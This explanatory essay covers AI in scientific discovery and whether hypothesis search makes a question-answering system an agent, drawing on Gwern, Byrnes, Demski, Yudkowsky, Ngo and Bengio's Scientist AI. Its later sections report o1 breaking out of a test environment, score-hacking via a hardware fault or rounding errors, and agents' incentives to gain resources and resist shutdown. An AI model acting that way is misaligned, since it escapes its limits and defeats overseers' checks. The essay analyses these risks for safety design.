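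The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar added experiments to this picture in 1988. They taught people to program a toy vehicle and asked them to discover what its RPT key did. RPT 3 repeated the last three steps once, but most participants assumed at first that it would repeat something three times. Klahr and Dunbar described the task as a search in two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Some participants thought of the right rule by searching their memories, after only a few tests. Others ran out of hypotheses and tried one program after another until they noticed a pattern, which took about twice as many experiments. The difficult step for both groups was to see that the number might mean how many steps to repeat, not how many times to repeat them. Experiments can therefore suggest new hypotheses as well as eliminate existing ones.

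### Poincaré on the omnibus

The mathematician Henri Poincaré described a discovery that didn't feel like a search. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that a certain type of function couldn't exist. One night, after drinking black coffee, he lay awake while ideas seemed to collide and join up, and by morning he had shown that some of these functions do exist. Later, while stepping onto an omnibus on a geological excursion and not thinking about mathematics, he suddenly realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain at once, and checked the result when he got home.

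Poincaré explained his sudden insight as the result of a search. He thought that the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations, and that a feeling for mathematical beauty selects only the promising ones. If he was right, insight seems sudden because people become aware only of the successful combination. But he couldn't observe the combinations that failed, and he could have had the same experience if his trained memory had produced the right connection directly. In either case, the insight came after two weeks of deliberate work and before a proof. When a language model writes down a good idea without any visible alternatives, researchers have the same difficulty telling whether it searched for the idea.

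### Who chose the variables?

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, object that programs like Simon's solve only the easy part of science, and that the hard part is deciding what needs explaining, which quantities matter and what counts as a good explanation. Someone had to do all this before giving BACON its two columns of relevant numbers. Kepler had earlier tried to explain the planets' distances by fitting the five regular solids between their spheres, and rules for multiplying and dividing columns would not have corrected that idea.

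Their main example is STAHLp, a program that rediscovered the role of oxygen. Chemists once believed that metals give off a substance called phlogiston when heated and turn into a powder called calx. STAHLp started with two beliefs:

- Mercury consists of mercury calx and phlogiston.
- Mercury calx consists of mercury and a colorless gas.

Together these imply that mercury calx contains itself plus two other substances, which is impossible. STAHLp listed possible corrections and chose the one that changed its other beliefs least, which was to add the gas (oxygen) alongside mercury in the first statement.

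Battleday and Gershman argue that STAHLp's programmers had already done the difficult work. Most chemists in continental Europe didn't think that air could combine chemically with other substances, so "oxygen" wouldn't have been a permissible answer. Many also thought that substances could vanish, so an equation that failed to balance wasn't necessarily a problem. The programmers selected two facts from a large, contradictory body of evidence. Before he had the problem that STAHLp solved, Antoine Lavoisier, the real discoverer, had to decide that air belonged in chemistry, measure it before and after reactions, and insist that the total weight stay the same.

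Farr's records had the same limitation. They contained no entry for microbes, so any pattern found in them would have involved only elevation, air and deaths. Djajadikerta describes a similar modern case, in which a network was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits accurately but formed no representation of gravity, relying instead on a patchwork of statistical regularities.

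### Concepts from elsewhere

A later version of BACON gives Simon's side a partial answer, because it could introduce quantities that nobody had measured. Given only the names of some objects and measurements of how they behaved together, it could assign each object a number, such as a mass, that made the law simple. This is a small example of inventing a concept by search, but the programmers still decided that the concept would be a number attached to an object.

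Language models don't have such a fixed vocabulary. They can write down any definition a scientist could, so they can in principle reach the right concept, but it may be so improbable that finding it takes a very long search. Bisht and colleagues think current training makes this worse, because models learn from literature that favors accepted views and further training on human preferences narrows their answers. When the team asked 12 models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers converged on similar ideas. If training does narrow answers in this way, taking more samples won't help much.

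Bisht and colleagues do accept that models can connect separate fields, and results from 2026 support this. The unit distance proof applied sequences of number fields to a problem about points in the plane. Robin's 2026 paper includes a second proposal, that an experimental drug called KL001 could help cells in the eye clear debris by changing their daily rhythm. Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal of this mechanism. ERA provides a more systematic test. Its team had it combine 55 pairs of existing methods for gene data, and 24 of the combinations did better than both of the original methods.

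Much human discovery consists of borrowing concepts, although this requires less than inventing them. Poincaré's insight connected his functions to an existing geometry, and Djajadikerta notes that Darwin took ideas from geology and economics. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found that none contained a component entirely new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, and 72% of them combined published components. The models' failure to invent anything is therefore weak evidence that they differ from people, at least on problems that take a few days.

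Models seem to differ more from people in choosing which ideas to pursue. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did much worse on specific approaches. This measure would count even a brilliant proposal as a failure if nobody else had the same idea.

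A better test is hard to design because a new concept may have no immediate advantage. Hendrik Lorentz explained experiments on the speed of light by proposing that objects shrink as they move through an invisible medium, the ether. Einstein's theory of relativity did without the ether, and at first the two theories explained the known data about equally well. Relativity gained its advantage later, when it led to results such as the equivalence of mass and energy. A system that had produced both theories in 1905 would have needed more than the known data to judge which would lead to further discoveries. Simplicity is a useful but unreliable guide, since some simple theories, such as the "plum pudding" model of the atom, were wrong. A network could in principle learn this kind of judgment from the history of science, but it would have few such revolutions to learn from.

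## Does searching over hypotheses make a question-answering system an agent?

A scientist who picks the most informative experiment is planning. If an AI system needs the same skill to answer hard questions, it may be difficult to build one that only answers questions. Companies apply the word "agent" to almost any model that uses tools on its own, but many safety researchers reserve it for a system that chooses actions for their effects on the world. They worry about such systems because nearly any goal gives a capable agent reasons to gain resources and to stop people from switching it off.

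Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued early on that search needn't produce an agent. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes his example of Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each one, and displays the best. In Karnofsky's account, such software first calculates which action would maximize some quantity. It then either shows the result to a person, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. Search belongs to the first step, so in his view even a very powerful search can be part of a tool.

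### From choosing computations to choosing actions

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that agents will beat tools even at answering questions. A system that can't check every possible answer has to decide which to examine, how long to spend on each, and what data to look at next. Gwern treats these decisions as actions, which a system can learn to choose better through reinforcement learning.

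A system that chooses its measurements can need far fewer of them. Suppose a material changes from stable to unstable at some unknown point on a scale from 0 to 1. Finding that point to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 measurements at random places. A system that chooses where to measure can start in the middle, find which half contains the change, and repeat the process on that half. Ten measurements are enough, because each one halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a general result of this form, in which the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

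The same reasoning applies to choosing training data, searching the internet and running experiments, and Gwern sees no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment. He also gives a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because when actions don't help, it can answer and do nothing else. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to do nothing, and it doesn't establish whether acting helps with a particular question.

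The safety researcher Steven Byrnes once hoped that a system trained only on prediction could become both very capable and safe. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he explains that he came to believe general intelligence probably also requires reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might be needed for original ideas because a predictor learns from what people have already written, and nobody has written down the idea that solves an open problem. A system may have to try many lines of thought and learn which kinds are worth pursuing. Byrnes still thinks prediction could supply the system's model of the world, which a separate part would use to plan and act.

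In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether a system could have some of these abilities without the others. Ngo thought that systems trained mainly to understand the world could become more intelligent than people while being much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that skills that look separate can use mostly the same mechanisms. For example, training a system to drive red cars well also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. He thought that proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world all use a general ability to search for inputs that lead to a high-scoring result.

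Ngo objected that people have these abilities together partly because they evolved from ancestors who had to survive and compete for power. A network trained on mathematics gets no reward for either. The two agreed that people tend to misjudge how closely abilities are connected when they don't know how those abilities work, but disagreed about whether people overestimate or underestimate the connection.

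### What a proof search ranks

A search for a proof and a search for an action can be written in the same form:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \ \text{check}(x, y), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a \ \mathbb{E}\big[U(w) \mid a\big].$$

On the left, x is a statement, y is a possible proof, and the check returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. On the right, a is an action, w is the resulting state of the world, and U measures how desirable that state is. A proof's validity depends only on the statement and the proof, so buying more computers or deceiving a mathematician can't make an invalid proof valid, though either might improve w. AlphaProof's search also ends once Lean accepts a proof, because there is nothing left to improve.

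Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He pointed out that human mathematicians do pursue goals, such as proving a smaller theorem to help prove a larger one, and that a network might need an outer program like AlphaZero's to direct its search. But he thought such a program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. He said it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that wasn't an agent. AlphaProof has roughly the design he described, though it is not superhuman.

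He thought science was harder to separate from agency, for several reasons. People have to understand and judge the answers, whereas a program can check a formal proof. Scientific hypotheses are about the real world, so the system has to model that world. And designing an experiment means looking for a setup whose consequences will distinguish between hypotheses, which is planning. He thought analyzing data that the system had no part in collecting would be more dangerous than mathematics, but maybe less dangerous than active science.

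A useful test for these cases, from Byrnes, is whether any step of an algorithm is more likely to happen because of its expected effects outside the algorithm. If not, the same steps would happen for the same reasons even if the program ran encrypted in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. AlphaProof's search has no such step, since it chooses a tactic only for what the tactic does to the proof.

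A search can fail this test by accident. Byrnes describes a program that happens to trigger a hardware fault that raises its own recorded score. Trial and error would keep and improve this behavior because of the higher score. Ordinary gradient calculations wouldn't, because they include only the operations that the programmers intended. AlphaEvolve used rounding errors in a mild, purely numerical version of the same problem.

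The reply about proofs also doesn't cover requests for plans, where the search has to rank states of the world even if the system only prints its answer. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* recounts a conversation in which one participant attributes the danger to the difficulty of the search itself, not to the AI that decides or acts. A search for powerful plans may return a harmful one unless someone specifies everything the plan must avoid. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the user's most useful resource may be the AI system itself, so the best plan could be to let it act as an agent. A tool could recommend this without having a goal of its own.

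### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can try any candidate, see how good it is and try another, and only the final choice matters. Many methods for designing a circuit or fitting a curve work this way. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and each turn the missile makes affects where it can go next.

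Control doesn't require search. A thermostat controls a room's temperature by following a simple rule, without comparing alternatives, while a chess program controls one real game by searching through many imagined continuations. Demski wrote partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues, whose definition of an optimizer covers search but leaves out control. A system without internal search could therefore fall outside their definition and still steer the world effectively.

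The distinction only partly answers Gwern's argument. Demski observes that an efficient search has a controller inside it. Every evaluation uses computing time, so deciding what to try next is a control problem whose goal is to find the answer quickly. AlphaProof's formula for choosing the next tactic is a small controller of this type. It controls how the program uses a fixed computing budget, which is harmless as long as the program can't also take steps to increase that budget.

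The time, resources and risk involved in checking matter too. If checking takes almost none of these, a system can try everything and needs no skill at choosing. If it can't check anything before committing itself, Demski says, the problem becomes one of pure control. Lean can reject thousands of bad proofs without any harm. An experiment may take months, use up a rare sample or put a patient at risk, so a system that chooses experiments has to consider what each will do to the world. This is a good reason to accept Yudkowsky's line between mathematics and active science, although it is a matter of degree. Demski offers no formal definition and admits he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

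### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a question-answering system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. Another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. In simplified form, the probability of an answer y to a question x is

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_h P(h \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, h),$$

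where D is the data and h is a theory.

In the invented cholera example, the low-lying district with clean water has a 90% chance of many deaths if bad air causes cholera and a 10% chance if bad water does. Suppose the data make bad air 60% likely. The system should then predict many deaths with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. A system that used only the more likely theory would give 90%, which is far too confident.

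There are too many possible theories to add up, so trained networks would have to approximate the sum. Generating theories and weighing them against the data is still a search over hypotheses. But a theory's score depends on how plausible it is and how well it explains the data, not on what would happen if people believed it. Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. They want to keep the intelligence, remove the goals and tightly restrict how the system can affect the world.

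They also argue that the correct probability is unique once the data and the starting assumptions are fixed. An ideal system therefore couldn't pick an answer because of the effects that answer would have. A real network only approximates the ideal, and its errors could leave some room to do so. The system also has to decide which theories to generate first and when to stop, so Gwern's point about choosing computations still applies.

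Experiments are a harder case. Scientist AI could estimate how much each experiment would reveal and leave the choice to people. But if people always run the top-ranked experiment, the system is in effect choosing. Careful human review also limits speed. As Gwern notes about people who oversee trading programs, if review takes half the total time, speeding up everything else cannot make the process more than twice as fast.

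### Four levels of search and access

These arguments apply differently to different systems:

| System | What it chooses | By what standard | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass prediction, such as the Lyapunov network's single guess | An answer, without comparing complete alternatives | Patterns learned in training | People who use the answer |
| Search with a fixed verifier, such as AlphaProof | Proof steps, and which to explore next | Lean's checks and a learned estimate of the remaining distance | Its search tree and its use of a set budget |
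| Long reasoning, such as the unit distance model | Ideas, calculations and when to stop | The request and its own learned judgment | Its later reasoning, and people who read the answer |
| Agents with code, internet access and colleagues | All of these, plus programs to run, sites to visit and messages to send | The task, its own judgment and feedback from others | Files, websites, other agents and people |

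One-pass prediction involves no search, but it can still influence the world. Byrnes imagines people who secretly read a model's stock predictions. They buy a stock when the model predicts its price will rise, which pushes the price up, and do nothing when it predicts a fall. Predictions of a rise therefore come true more often, and if training continues on the results, the model gradually stops predicting falls. It has learned to make self-fulfilling prophecies without comparing plans. Training on text that already exists avoids this problem, because no prediction can change what the text contains.

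A search with a fixed verifier, such as AlphaProof's, is the clearest case of selection. AlphaProof can abandon a branch and return to an earlier state, and its mistakes affect only its own computation. Scientist AI would also search without acting, but it would lack an equally reliable check, because no program can confirm that a probability is right for a single question the way Lean can confirm a proof.

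When a model reasons at length, it has to judge its own ideas as well as produce them, and it can set intermediate goals. It directly controls only its own line of thought. Yudkowsky noted that no one could run GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at a greater search depth, and he expected that a truly dangerous system would allow this. Reasoning models allow it, since their users can let them think for longer.

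How a model is trained may matter more than what it can access. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that as AIs train on harder problems, they become more driven and behave more like agents. Results from 2026 give this some indirect support. A general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and general-purpose models also did the work in the Navier–Stokes run. So the most successful systems weren't the narrow theorem provers that Yudkowsky considered easiest to keep from becoming agents. But their success at mathematics doesn't show that they had lasting goals outside it.

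With code, internet access and colleagues, a system also controls part of the world. Some of its actions can't be undone, such as sending a message that someone then reads. A verifier at the end doesn't help much, because a proof checker like Lean checks only the proof, not what the agent did to get it. If Anyone Builds It cites a case where OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Getting around an obstacle, as o1 did, is goal-directed behavior, even if the goal lasts only as long as the task.

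The same network can be at either of the last two levels, depending on what its developer connects it to. The presence of search is therefore a poor guide to whether a system is an agent, and it is more informative to look at what the search ranks and what the system can change while searching.

### What designers would have to build

If hard questions require search, the designer of a question-answering system can't make it safe by leaving search out. The most cautious design would search only over things like proofs or programs, with a verifier the search can't alter and a budget it can't increase. People would run any experiments and give the system the results. This design would work well for much of mathematics, but less well for drug discovery or new scientific concepts, where no quick and complete check exists.

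A designer could also limit how long the system can work on a problem. Ngo suggested training an AI to do experiments lasting hours or days, so that it would lose track of what it was doing over weeks. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's attention span was a sensible tactic, though not enough to make it safe. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL trained on passages of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000, so training on short tasks doesn't guarantee a short attention span. A strict limit would also rule out efforts like the 88-hour Navier–Stokes run.

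If search proved unnecessary, a designer could use a predictor that answers in one pass and has no tools. It would have no budget to expand and no outside steps to monitor. People would still need to check its answers, but a separate verifier can do that without choosing what to try next. They would also have to keep the effects of its predictions out of its training data, or at least tell it how people had used those predictions, which is one of Byrnes's remedies for the stock market problem.

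The network might still search without the outer search program, because training could produce a search inside the forward pass, as the studies of Leela suggest. It might also have learned from agents that acted in the world. A designer would need to examine the network's internal workings and training history as well as its answers.
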